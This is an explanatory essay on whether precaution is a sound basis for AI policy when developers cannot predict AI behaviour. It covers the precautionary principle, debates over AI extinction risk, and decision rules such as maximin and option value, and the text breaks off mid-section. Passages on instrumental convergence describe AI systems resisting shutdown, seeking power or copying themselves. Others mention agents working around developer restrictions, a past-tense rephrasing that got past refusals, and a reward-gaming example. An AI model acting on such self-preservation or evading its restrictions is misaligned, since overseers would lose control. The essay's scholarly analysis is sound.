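# Is precaution without full understanding of AI behaviour a sound basis for safety policy?

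## What does it mean to be cautious about AI without understanding it?

Precaution means protecting against a possible harm before anyone has established how large it is or how it would come about. Governments have taken precautions against air pollution, food additives and new chemicals, and some researchers and officials now ask whether they should do the same for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They ask because the companies that build the most capable AI systems cannot fully explain why those systems behave as they do, and experts disagree about what more powerful systems would do. Governments could study the systems before making rules, or they could take precautions now, as a chemist wears gloves and uses a fume hood when handling an unlabelled bottle.

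### Why developers cannot look up what a system will do

For most of the field's history, AI researchers worked out what a task required, wrote a component for each part of it and joined the components together. The *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), which the Berkeley computer scientist submitted to a United States Senate forum on AI, compares this approach to aeronautics or electronics. Engineers could mostly predict how a system would behave and could usually tell in advance whether a design change would improve it.

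Deep learning, the method behind today's leading systems, works differently. Developers start with a neural network, a mathematical function whose output depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. At first the output is gibberish. To make a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, developers run the network on an enormous body of text and have it predict each next word. A program measures how far each prediction was from the word that followed, and an algorithm shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After many repetitions, the network produces fluent text. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores may come from human raters or from an automatic check, such as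 whether a piece of code runs.

People write an AI system's training program, choose its data and decide what earns a high score, but nobody writes down what it should do when a frightened user asks about chest pain. That behaviour comes from the weights learned in training. A programmer can print any weight, but a single one means almost nothing because the network spreads each piece of information across a huge number of them. Russell calls such networks black boxes because hardly anyone can make sense of their internals, even with full access. Some researchers try to trace how particular inputs lead to particular outputs, but their techniques still rest on large simplifying assumptions.

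A developer can know exactly what a system scored on a test and still not know what it will do elsewhere. An engineer who has tested a steel beam under ten different loads can predict how it will behave under an eleventh, because a theory explains how steel responds to load. Nobody has a comparable theory of trained networks, so a developer who uses test results to predict behaviour in new conditions has to assume that those conditions are similar enough to the tests, and sometimes they are not. In one experiment, researchers gave language models extra training to make them sound warmer. The altered models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as the original models on standard benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions).

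People who call AI "unpredictable" may be referring to its abilities, its behaviour or its goals. Its abilities are what it can do under favourable conditions. Testers can miss an ability because they never asked for it in the right way, or because it appears only once someone connects the system to new tools. Its behaviour is what it does in a given situation, which can depend on small details. For example, models that normally refuse a harmful request have answered it when researchers put it in the past tense. Its goals are the outcomes it tends to bring about across different situations, whether or not anyone intended them.

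Developers can know an AI system's goal and ability without being able to predict what it will do. Chess programmers specify their program's goal, checkmate, and can measure its ability well from its results against rated opponents, but they often cannot say which move it will make in a position they have not analysed. With language models, the goals are obscure as well. Russell told the Senate forum that nobody knew what objectives these models had, since developers had trained them to imitate human writing and they might have absorbed human goals in the process. Reinforcement learning has become more important since he wrote, and it lets developers choose a scoring rule. However, the rule captures only part of what they want, and training can produce a tendency towards something that merely happened to accompany high scores.

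### Risk and uncertainty

A motor insurer cannot tell which of its customers will crash this year, but it can estimate quite closely from its records how many will. The economist Frank Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, used the word "risk" only for cases like this, where people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances. A person deciding whether to give up a job and open a town's first café has no record of similar cases to count. Knight called this "uncertainty", which he said arises because the situation is too unusual for anyone to group it with others like it.

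The line is less sharp in practice than these examples suggest. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), points out that the only clear-cut cases of known probability are textbook ones, with dice and coins assumed to be fair. Treating any other decision as one under risk, where the probabilities are known, simplifies it. That is reasonable for a machine part whose failure rate engineers have learned from long, well-documented use, but much less so for a new type of part, for which they have only expert estimates that need constant updating. An advanced AI system is closer to the new part, because the existing record covers earlier, weaker systems. Some experts do put a percentage on the chance of an AI catastrophe, but they base it on judgement rather than a count of past cases.

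People can be uncertain in this sense and still know a good deal. Hansson's example is the climate, where many details can't be predicted but the main causes and the general direction of change are beyond reasonable doubt. People in this debate disagree about whether anyone can make similarly firm statements about advanced AI.

### The precautionary principle

Lawmakers faced a similar problem half a century ago. According to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), the precautionary principle began to emerge as an explicit idea in the 1970s, when German scientists and officials were trying to deal with dying forests. They could not be sure of the cause, though air pollution was one possibility. The German name, *Vorsorgeprinzip*, implies foresight as well as caution. Germany's federal air pollution law of 15 March 1974 already contained the core of the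 idea. Its purpose, as reproduced in *Federal Immissions Control Act* by the Umweltbundesamt, Germany's environment agency, was to protect people and nature from harmful environmental effects and to take precautions against such effects arising.

The Umweltbundesamt explains in *Precautionary principle* (2021) that an older rule required the prevention of damage that officials could foresee with reasonable probability. Precaution covers cases where they know too little about the nature, extent, likelihood or causes of the damage to judge whether it is reasonably probable. The state can act on plausible or serious indications of danger without being convinced that the danger is real. It can respond with a ban or with a measure meant only to get more information.

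The best-known wording of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", governments may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. They may still decline to act because a measure would not work or costs too much for what it achieves. Other versions are more demanding, and the strongest forbid an activity until its proponents have shown it to be safe, so the precautionary principle is better understood as a family of rules.

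The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) set out how European Union officials should use the principle. They may invoke it only after they have identified potentially dangerous effects, and only if a scientific evaluation, as complete as possible, still leaves the risk too uncertain to determine. Any measure they take must be proportionate to their chosen level of protection and consistent with past measures in similar cases. They must weigh the benefits and costs of acting against those of not acting, and review the measure as the science develops. The Commission distinguished this approach from seeking zero risk and accepted that doing nothing is sometimes the right response.

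None of these texts was written with AI in mind. Principle 15 concerns the environment, and the Commission's guidance adds human, animal and plant health. Anyone who applies the precautionary principle to AI is extending it, and has to show that the reasoning still holds.

### The argument in four premises

Applied to AI, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. Nobody can reliably say what advanced AI systems will do in new conditions.
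2. Some of the things they might do would be very harmful and hard to reverse.
3. Some protections work across many possible behaviours.
4. The cost of those protections is acceptable.

Therefore society should adopt those protections before its understanding of AI is complete.

Premise 1 is true only if AI models' unpredictability extends to harmful behaviour and neither testing nor theory removes it. Developers and users can still understand a model in part. For example, a programmer who uses a coding model every day can predict much of what it will produce. Unpredictability in harmless output, such as poems that surprise a model's makers, is not enough to make the premise true. The premise would be false if developers could show, with numbers, that a given kind of harmful behaviour stays below some very low rate even in conditions they have not tried.

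Premise 2 requires a plausible account of how a system's behaviour could lead to serious harm, even if nobody can say how likely that harm is. Saying that "anything might happen" would not meet the Commission's condition that officials first identify a potentially dangerous effect. Russell's candidates for such an effect include systems that copy themselves or break into other computers. He adds that software can do damage without a body because it can already send messages, buy goods and services, and hire people. The harm must also be hard to undo. This is clearest when a developer publishes a model's weights, because the developer cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education programme at the University of Texas, accepts that the possible harms are grave but questions whether the science is settled enough to trigger the precautionary principle,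 given how sharply experts disagree.

The chemist's gloves illustrate premise 3. They stop many substances, so the chemist can put them on before learning what is in the bottle, but they are useless against a gas. A precaution can therefore work without knowledge of a hazard's exact nature, but it still depends on how the hazard reaches people. The European Environment Agency gives the example of the London physician John Snow. In September 1854 he found that nearly all the people who had died in a local cholera outbreak had drunk from one street pump, and at his urging the authorities removed its handle. Nobody then knew what cholera was, and Robert Koch announced his discovery of the bacterium only thirty years later, but Snow could recommend a precaution because he had identified how the disease spread. Most medical authorities believed that it travelled through the air, and a precaution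 based on that belief would have left the pump running.

For AI, the corresponding protections would be limits on the computers and accounts a system can reach, records of its actions, or a way to shut it down that does not depend on the system itself. They apply whether a harmful action comes from a strange goal, a malfunction or a malicious user. Premise 3 is true to the extent that these measures cover the ways harm would occur and that a more capable system could not get round them.

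Cost, in premise 4, includes what people give up as well as what they spend. If Snow had been wrong, the result would have been some angry and inconvenienced residents. With AI, the cost depends on the measure. Record-keeping takes little money or effort, while a halt to development would delay whatever good the technology would have done. Ethics Unwrapped reports an objection by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein that precaution tends to count the harms of a new technology and overlook the harms of restricting it. It mentions vaccine development and the prediction of protein structures as benefits at stake. A person can therefore consistently accept the argument for one protection and reject it for another.

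Even if all four premises are true, the "should" in the conclusion needs further support. Judging a precaution's drawbacks acceptable means weighing them against the harm it might prevent. Under uncertainty, nobody has the probability normally used in that comparison, so the argument also needs a rule for choosing without it.

### Two positions that are easy to confuse with it

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was studying the dangers of advanced AI long before ChatGPT came out in 2022, also wants strong action before anyone understands these systems, but for different reasons. MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), where "it" is superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human beings at nearly every mental task. "Are you saying we need provably safe AI?", a page on the book's website, rejects the idea of acting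 out of an "abundance of caution". The warning is like saying that a car is heading for a cliff, not that its seatbelts are faulty.

MIRI does not ask for proof of safety. A proof about a computer holds only as far as its assumptions match the physical machine, and the page gives an example in which they did not. Attackers rapidly changed the memory cells on either side of a protected cell, which disturbed it electrically and altered its contents without the attackers writing to it. MIRI accepts that society should take justified risks. But it claims that developers who build superintelligence with present methods would give it drives only loosely related to what they intended, and that human extinction would be the predictable result.

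The two cases for action therefore have different weak points. Showing that catastrophe was possible but improbable would refute *If Anyone Builds It*, but the four-premise argument would stand as long as broad protections were available at little sacrifice. If every useful protection required great sacrifice, premise 4 would be hard to defend, but the case in *If Anyone Builds It* would still stand because people who are sure of catastrophe will give up almost anything to prevent it.

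Critics of precaution hold that rules should follow evidence of harm. They can agree that nobody knows what advanced AI will do and still reject precaution, because they think regulators who have not yet seen the harm cannot tell which protections would work and may choose ones that do damage.

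## Does not knowing an AI's goals make it more or less worrying?

Some people find it alarming that nobody knows what advanced AI will do. Others agree that nobody knows, but say this is a reason not to put much faith in predictions of disaster. The economist Tyler Cowen and the blogger Scott Alexander argued about this in March 2023.

### The "safe uncertainty fallacy"

Cowen (2023), in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, recommends "radical agnosticism". His argument runs roughly as follows.

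1. Nobody is good at predicting the medium-term or long-term effects of a radical new technology. Nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would lead to.
2. AI is a technology of that kind.
3. Every specific story about its future is therefore unlikely, including the one in which it kills everyone.
4. A persuasive disaster story is weak evidence, because destruction is much easier to picture than the ways in which a society might hold together.
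5. The calm period that most living Americans have known is ending anyway, so giving up AI would not preserve it.

Cowen concludes that society should "take the plunge", though he doesn't expect the change to be painless. He links the printing press to Europe's wars of religion and the writings of Hitler and Lenin, but would still choose to have it. He also supports work on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims people want, and has funded some of it.

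Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), where "MR" is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution. He accused Cowen of going straight from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine". If astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth, he argued, nobody would be comforted by having no idea what it was going to do.

Alexander then considered whether a missing step could rescue the argument. Cowen might be relying on a base rate, meaning how often something has happened in similar cases. Humans have made perhaps a hundred major inventions since they began farming, and none has wiped them out, which suggests a rate close to zero. But by Alexander's count, a more intelligent species has replaced a less intelligent one about a dozen times in human ancestry, and the older species died out each time, which suggests a rate close to 100%. Choosing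 between these rates requires an argument for grouping AI with past inventions or with more intelligent species.

Or Cowen might mean that extinction is only one of many possible futures, so if there are a hundred, its probability is 1%. By that reasoning, the estimated risk would fall whenever someone thought of another future. The futures also differ in how specific they are. "The aliens want to study us" includes far more possibilities than "the aliens' religion requires them to give us gingerbread", so there is no reason to give them equal probabilities.

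The last possibility is a rule that treats a danger as zero until someone proves it exists. Alexander compares this to doctors saying in the first weeks of Covid-19 that there was no evidence that the virus spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

His own estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction was 33%. He added that a person who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. This rule has the same fault as counting futures, because the result depends on how the alternatives are divided. "AI kills everyone" gets 50% if the only alternative is that it doesn't, but a third if the alternatives are that AI takes power but leaves people alive, and that it does neither.

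### A stronger version of Cowen's argument

The AI researcher Richard Ngo offered a more sympathetic reading of people like Cowen in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023), named after Frank Knight's idea of uncertainty. When people discuss unprecedented events, some report what their own picture of the world implies, while others first allow for the chance that their picture is wrong in a way they cannot see. Ngo imagines someone two hundred years ago being asked whether physics would be the fastest-moving science in 2023. That person could have considered every science they knew and still missed computer science.

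Two people can therefore find the same arguments convincing and give very different probabilities of catastrophe. One who sees almost no way for humanity to survive advanced AI might say 90%, while another who agrees but distrusts all such forecasts might say 10%. Ngo thinks listeners often reject the 90% as unknowable and never consider the reasons behind it.

On this reading, Cowen claims that long arguments about unprecedented events usually fail, so they should not move anyone far from their starting view. That is sensible, but it leaves open what the starting view should be. Ngo suggests dividing a belief into shares for "true", "false" and "unknown". He observes that people tend to add the unknown share to "false" when they think the other side has the burden of proof, and he calls this unprincipled. Cowen seems to do the same when he treats what he cannot foresee as though it would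 turn out tolerably.

A commenter on Ngo's post took Cowen's main point to be that modern civilisation rests on an optimistic attitude to uncertainty, in which people act on their own judgement, and that it should carry on with what has worked. This is a better argument than the one Alexander attacked, but it no longer rests on our not knowing what AI will do. It holds only if AI resembles fire and the printing press in the ways that matter. People who are worried about AI deny that it does, because AI could make plans of its own and a printing press cannot.

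This reading also leaves open a gap in step 3, because a class of disasters can be fairly likely even when each disaster in it is unlikely. A faulty toaster, a forgotten candle and a lightning strike may each be unlikely to burn a house down this year, but a smoke alarm is still worth buying because it responds to all of them. Policy likewise has to deal with the whole class of disasters.

Step 5 is about the downsides of restraint. Cowen (2023) stressed these two months later in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, arguing that people worried about AI were too willing to reduce freedom and strengthen the state over a danger that is far from certain. He could be right about that whatever the probabilities are.

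### How little the arithmetic settles

Suppose a disaster requires three things: somebody builds a capable enough system, the system has a harmful aim, and the safeguards fail. An observer can say only that each has a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, given that the ones before it have happened. Their estimate of the probability of disaster could then be anywhere from 0.001 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) to 0.729 (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

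Choosing the middle of each range gives 0.125, or one in eight. That estimate is arbitrary, though it looks moderate, because the observer had no more reason to choose 0.5 than 0.2 or 0.8. It also depends on how many steps someone divides the story into. Cowen makes fun of nine-part arguments for doom, and nine steps at 0.5 each give only 0.2%. But a person can divide any story into nine steps, and the later steps may be much more likely than not once the early ones have happened.

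Averages can mislead too. Suppose each of the three probabilities is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. The average risk across the eight possible combinations is again 0.125, but half of them put the risk below 1%, and most of the average comes from the one in which all three probabilities are 0.9. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, used similar reasoning to argue that the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is more likely than not to be under 3%, with a best estimate of about 1.6%. To get such a result, a forecaster has to say how plausible each possible figure is. That takes knowledge the observer in the example does not have, so ignorance alone does not show that the risk is either low or high.

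### Why counting possible goals does not help

Another way to estimate the risk from an AI whose goals are unknown is to treat every possible goal as equally likely and ask what share of them would be bad for people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that a system of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal, a claim he calls the orthogonality thesis. If an AI's goal were drawn at random from all possible goals, it would be very unlikely to be human welfare.

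The share of possible goals that favour staying on depends on how someone counts the outcomes. Suppose a machine can either be switched off, which is one outcome, or stay on and reach any of nine others. If each outcome is equally likely to be its goal, the machine prefers to stay on nine times out of ten. If 91 harmless idle states, such as counting one sheep or counting two sheep, replace "off" and each outcome is still equally likely, the machine's goal is an idle state 91 times out of a hundred, although nobody has learned anything new about that goal.

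Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes this objection to a mathematical result by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who proved that, under certain conditions, most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes favour actions that keep more options open. Since shutdown closes off every option, most reward assignments favour avoiding it. Thorstad adds Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that a system can enter but never leave. By the same theorem, most reward assignments now favour going there. If this shows that a system would go to Dreamland, then adding such a network is an easy way to make AI safe. One could reply that a sensible machine would see all of Dreamland as roughly one outcome, but that reply gives up the method of counting options that made shutdown look unattractive.

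Developers don't draw goals at random either. Thorstad points out that when he helps an old lady across the road, he could rob, blackmail or murder her instead. Having many harmful options doesn't make him more likely to choose one, because he didn't get his values at random but through his upbringing. Training shapes an AI system's goals in a similar way, though not always as intended. He cites a program that was rewarded for having as few unwatered tomatoes in view as possible and learned to put a bucket over its head. Finding out how training affects goals requires experiments rather than a count of possible minds.

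### Aims that many goals share

We may be able to predict what a system would do without knowing its goal. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that almost any goal-directed system would develop the same few intermediate aims without anyone programming them in. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) summarises these aims as becoming more efficient, keeping its goal from being changed, acquiring resources and avoiding being shut down. In Stuart Russell's example, a robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to stay switched on because it cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead. Bostrom later named the idea instrumental convergence and gave a similar list.

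If a sufficiently capable AI system is likely to resist shutdown whether its goal is to cure cancer or to calculate digits of pi, a government can take precautions against that resistance without knowing the system's goal.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), replied that Bostrom had confused the claim that something is useful to have with the claim that it is worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help Gallow with many of his goals, but he is not going to try to become a billionaire, because the attempt would take time he values more and would probably fail. Likewise, an AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to stockpile resources first, since that would delay the milk.

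Gallow then tested the idea with decision theory, the mathematics of rational choice. He imagined a superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random and asked which options it would choose more often than chance. With five options, for example, chance would give each 20%. He found that the agent tended to favour options that leave less to luck, preserve its present desires or give it more choices later. He found no general tendency to favour survival, resources, new technology or greater intelligence.

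Two of these tendencies conflict over whether an AI would seek power. The tendency to favour more choices later may encourage it, but the tendency to leave less to luck counts against it, because plans for gaining power tend to leave more to luck. Gallow has said that he does not know which would be stronger. The tendency to preserve desires is also disputed, as Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals.

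Thorstad separates three claims: that power is useful for many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He illustrates the difference with his own attitude to money. Money helps with most of what he wants, and he works for a salary, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Only the third claim supports a forecast of catastrophe, and he finds no good argument for it.

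His evidence that training will instil similar scruples is weaker. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused and gave sound moral reasons. But a chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is a poor guide to what an agent will do in the middle of a long task, and current agents have sometimes worked around their developers' restrictions.

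The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), defends part of the original idea against Gallow and an earlier paper by Thorstad. He shows that power is useful for most goals in a precise sense, but that we can't always tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what it wants. For example, a fortune is more useful than a seat in parliament for building a telescope, but less useful for changing the law. This problem shrinks as an agent approaches absolute power, because an option that lets it bring about any outcome is at least as good for every goal as one that lets it bring about only some. Knowing about shared aims therefore helps most in predicting the behaviour of the systems that would be most dangerous, and rather little with other systems.

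*The Veto Variable* (2026) avoids the counting problem in another way. It treats people's ability to override an AI as a disadvantage to the system whatever its goal, without assuming how likely each goal is. But it concedes to Gallow that knowing the direction of a pressure but not its strength gives "an incentive, not a prediction".

These replies seriously weaken the claim that building a superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default. They weaken the four-premise argument for precaution less, because it needs only a plausible account of how harm could occur. A system with some incentive, of unknown strength, to avoid being switched off is a plausible hazard. That would justify an off switch the system cannot reach, but not much sacrifice. Thorstad insists that the present level of political concern needs a correspondingly strong argument, and the precautionary argument is not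 strong enough to justify halting AI development by itself.

### Are the probabilities good enough for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not act on forecasters' published estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI. Forecasters cannot count past cases, as a motor insurer does, because no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. A probability can also be derived from a theory. Astronomers do something like this for large asteroids, using thousands of small impacts and the known relationship between an impact's energy and its frequency, but nobody has an equivalent for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor call the estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers" because only personal judgement is left to support them.

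In a 2022 tournament, forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. The table gives each group's estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Forecasting experts | close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

Few of the participants changed their minds.

Narayanan and Kapoor show that a forecaster's record is almost no help in judging how well they predict rare events, so governments can't simply trust the forecasters with the best records on such risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of everything, but one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster might report 1% for a danger whose real chance is one in a million. Telling reliably which forecaster was better would take around a hundred million forecasts with one standard scoring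 method and about a trillion with another.

Their case against the numbers is convincing, but their conclusion is more open to question. They recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and would be helpful "even if the risk is negligible", and they reject restrictions on AI development as unnecessary and likely to increase the danger. A reader commenting on the essay asked how they could be so sure of that if uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument, and thought policies should also be helpful if the risk turned out to be high. Fire insurance wouldn't be worthwhile if the risk of fire were negligible, yet people are not foolish to buy it.

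Narayanan and Kapoor's answer is more about politics than probability. They hold that if reasonable people can reject a disputed belief, a government has no business restricting anyone's freedom because of it, so whoever proposes a restriction has to supply the evidence. In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, the philosopher Richard Y. Chappell argues that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive would call for urgent research and precautions. He puts the burden on those who disagree to say which premise they reject. Someone who distrusts all the estimates would find it hard to claim that the true figure is certainly below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that the 1% figure has no method behind it either, and that with billions of lives at stake it could be used to justify almost anything.

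### Can safety research do without prediction?

If nobody can predict what advanced AI will do, making it safe is difficult too. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in a contest essay for the funder Open Philanthropy, argue that prediction is a more basic problem than alignment, because to call a system aligned is to predict that it will tend to bring about acceptable outcomes.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that developers have to infer the goals of today's leading AI systems from behaviour, so they can't rely on knowing the goal as they can with a chess program. A robot trained to find the red square in a maze may have learned to solve mazes or to seek out red floors. Developers might not be able to tell which until the robot had red paint and could paint the floor instead of solving the maze.

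They also suspect that the problem cannot be solved. They claim that no intelligent system can know for certain how it will decide a question before thinking it through. So no fairly simple procedure can predict whether the system's decisions will be safe, because a clever enough system could run that procedure on itself and learn the result in advance.

The standard in this argument is higher than safety requires. It is possible to be quite sure that someone won't do a particular harmful thing without knowing exactly what they will do. A diner, for example, may not know which dish she will order but still be quite sure that she won't attack the waiter. The predictor also doesn't have to be simple, since developers could use more computing power to check a system than the system uses to think. And engineers rarely need certainty, because a low enough probability of failure is usually sufficient.

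Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right, though, that precaution still requires some prediction. People who set limits on an AI system don't have to forecast what it will do, but they do have to forecast how well the limits will work, much as a prison governor has to judge whether the walls will hold whatever the prisoners try. Forecasting how well the limits will work is easier only as long as the system cannot find a way round them that nobody thought of.

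### Asking optimists how humanity survives

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne turn the usual question round. As Kate Vredenburgh of the London School of Economics explains in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, most discussions assume that humanity will survive and ask what could go wrong. Cappelen and his colleagues start by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and ask what could prevent it. They give four "survival stories":

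- **Technical plateau:** AI never becomes capable enough to be a threat.
- **Cultural plateau:** people stop developing it, for example through a ban.
- **Alignment:** powerful systems exist but do not have goals that lead them to destroy humanity.
- **Perfect safety:** people can reliably stop any system that would.

Humanity dies out only if all four fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing once the ones before it have failed, the risk is about 6%. At 90% each, it is about 66%. These figures are no more reliable than those in the earlier example, because someone still has to supply the probabilities. The method is useful because optimists have to state what they are counting on, which other people can then examine.

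Cappelen and his colleagues think an accident is more likely than careful reflection to bring about a ban. Vredenburgh agrees, but notes that the accident would have to frighten governments without being so bad that nobody recovered from it. A regulator who kept the rules loose in the hope of such an accident would also be using the victims as a means to an end.

Vredenburgh also objects that harm can build up slowly. Banks can run down their cash reserves for years without visible trouble, until a shock they would once have survived brings down the whole system. Widespread use of fairly ordinary AI could weaken institutions in a similar way, so a technical plateau would not guarantee survival. She suggests testing how well whole social systems withstand shocks, as central banks have done with stress tests since the financial crisis.

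Cowen would probably decline to pick a survival story, since each is a specific scenario and he thinks all of those are unlikely. He would not see this as a problem for his view, because he expects people to muddle through unless someone shows otherwise. For Cappelen and his colleagues, declining every survival story means accepting that humanity will die. Each side wins if the other has the burden of proof, and more facts about probability will not settle who should have it. A government that must act before this is settled needs a decision rule such as maximin, which picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad.

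## Which decision rule turns ignorance into advice?

A decision rule is a procedure for choosing between options by comparing their possible outcomes. Some rules need a probability for every outcome, while others need only a list of outcomes. The precautionary principle is usually looser than either, because it covers whether a government may or must act but not which measure it should take.

### Weak and strong precaution

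The philosopher Lara Buchak (2019) distinguishes two versions of the precautionary principle in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*. In the weak version, uncertainty about serious harm is not a reason against taking precautions. In the strong version, it is a reason for taking them.

The Rio Declaration is weak in this sense. The usual example of a strong version is a statement agreed by about 35 scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists at a 1998 conference at Wingspread. It calls for precautions against threats to health or the environment even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity (reproduced in *Precautionary Principles*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The United Nations' World Charter for Nature (1982) is stricter. Under it, an activity "should not proceed" if people do not fully understand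 its potential adverse effects. Applied literally to AI, that rule would stop almost all development.

Critics say that the weak version is trivial, since no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking a precaution, and that the strong version is incoherent, since precautions can do harm too. The philosopher Daniel Steel argues in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that the weak version is not trivial, because it bars governments from using any decision rule that leads to inaction whenever the science is uncertain. Suppose a regulator will restrict AI systems only after a cost-benefit analysis that requires reliable probabilities. Nobody has such probabilities, so the regulator would wait indefinitely. The weak version rules out this approach but doesn't specify what the regulator should do instead.

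### A choice between release and delay

Suppose a developer has finished a new AI model and can either release it now or delay it for more testing. Each outcome gets a score for how good it is for society, with 0 for a world without the model. A safe model scores 100 if released now and 90 if released later, because people have to wait for the benefits. A dangerous model scores −10,000 if released. If the developer delays, testers find the danger and the model stays unreleased, which scores 0. These invented scores make it possible to compare the rules.

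| Option | Model is safe | Model is dangerous | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 100 | −10,000 | −10,000 | 10,000 |
| Delay | 90 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Maximin ranks options only by their worst possible outcomes. The worst outcome is 0 for delay and −10,000 for release, so delay ranks higher.

Minimax regret compares each result with the best the developer could have achieved in the same circumstances. If the model is safe, a developer who delayed gets 90 instead of 100 and has a regret of 10. If the model is dangerous, a developer who released it gets −10,000 instead of 0 and has a regret of 10,000. The rule is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, which is again delay.

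Expected value is an average of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If *p* is the chance that the model is dangerous, then:

- release is worth 100(1 − *p*) − 10,000*p*
- delay is worth 90(1 − *p*)

Delay is better when 10,000*p* is greater than 10(1 − *p*), which happens when *p*, the probability of danger, exceeds 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. A developer following this rule only needs to know whether *p* is above or below that figure.

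### What delay is worth

The example so far assumes that testing always finds the danger. Suppose instead that testing finds it only one time in ten, and that the developer eventually releases any model whose danger the testers missed. Delay then prevents only a tenth of the expected loss, so it has the higher expected value only if the chance of danger exceeds about 1%. Maximin no longer favours either option, because both can end at −10,000. It would favour releasing at once if a missed danger did slightly more damage after a delay. Minimax regret still favours delay, because releasing at once carries a regret of 10,000 if a test would have caught the danger.

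If testing finds nothing, delay causes a loss of 10 whenever the model is safe and prevents no loss when it is dangerous, so delay has no net benefit at any probability that the model is dangerous.

The value of a delay therefore depends entirely on what people learn or do during it. They might test the model, repair software it could attack or prepare emergency services. If nobody does any of this during a six-month pause, we lose six months of benefits and the danger stays the same.

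Poor testing weakens the case for delay further if the developer can also withhold the model for good, which is worth 0 whether or not the model is dangerous. If tests catch only one danger in ten, delay is then never the best option by expected value. Below a 1-in-101 chance of danger, immediate release is worth more than delay. Above it, release and delay are both worth less than 0, so the developer should withhold the model. But if tests always work, delay is better than withholding unless the model is certain to be dangerous.

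In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out the value of waiting in connection with wilderness. They studied choices in which one option is irreversible and the chooser may learn more later. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a rainforest. Someone who leaves it standing this year can still fell it next year, but nobody can restore it once it has gone. If people expect to learn more about what the forest is worth, leaving it standing has an extra value, because they will be able to act on what they learn. Economists call this option value, or quasi-option value. A calculation that treats the decision as now or never leaves it out and makes felling look better than it is.

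The same idea explains the results for the AI model. If the chance of danger is 0.5% and tests are perfect, being able to withhold a dangerous model avoids an average loss of 10,000 × 0.5%, or 50. This is the option value of delay, and it easily exceeds the loss of about 10 from waiting. If the tests catch one danger in ten, the option value falls to 5 and waiting is no longer worthwhile.

This argument does not require anyone to be unusually afraid of risk. A company deciding whether to build a factory has a similar reason to wait for information about demand. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) compared his result with later work on such investments. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2005) concluded that the result holds more widely than economists had thought, but can fail when people are very unwilling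 to give up consumption in one period for more in another.

Waiting can also be irreversible. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a century or more, so a government that delays cutting emissions cannot undo what is emitted in the meantime. With AI, a developer cannot recall published weights, but if delaying AI also delays a medicine, patients may die before it arrives. Any estimate of option value, the benefit of keeping choices open, therefore has to count the irreversible losses from both deploying AI and delaying it, as economists do when they model how fast society should adopt AI.

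### When to plan for the worst

Maximin is a poor rule for everyday choices. The Internet Encyclopedia gives the example of one option that yields 7 or 6 and another that yields 15 or 5, depending on circumstances. Maximin favours the first because its worst result is better by 1, even if the second is almost certain to yield 15.

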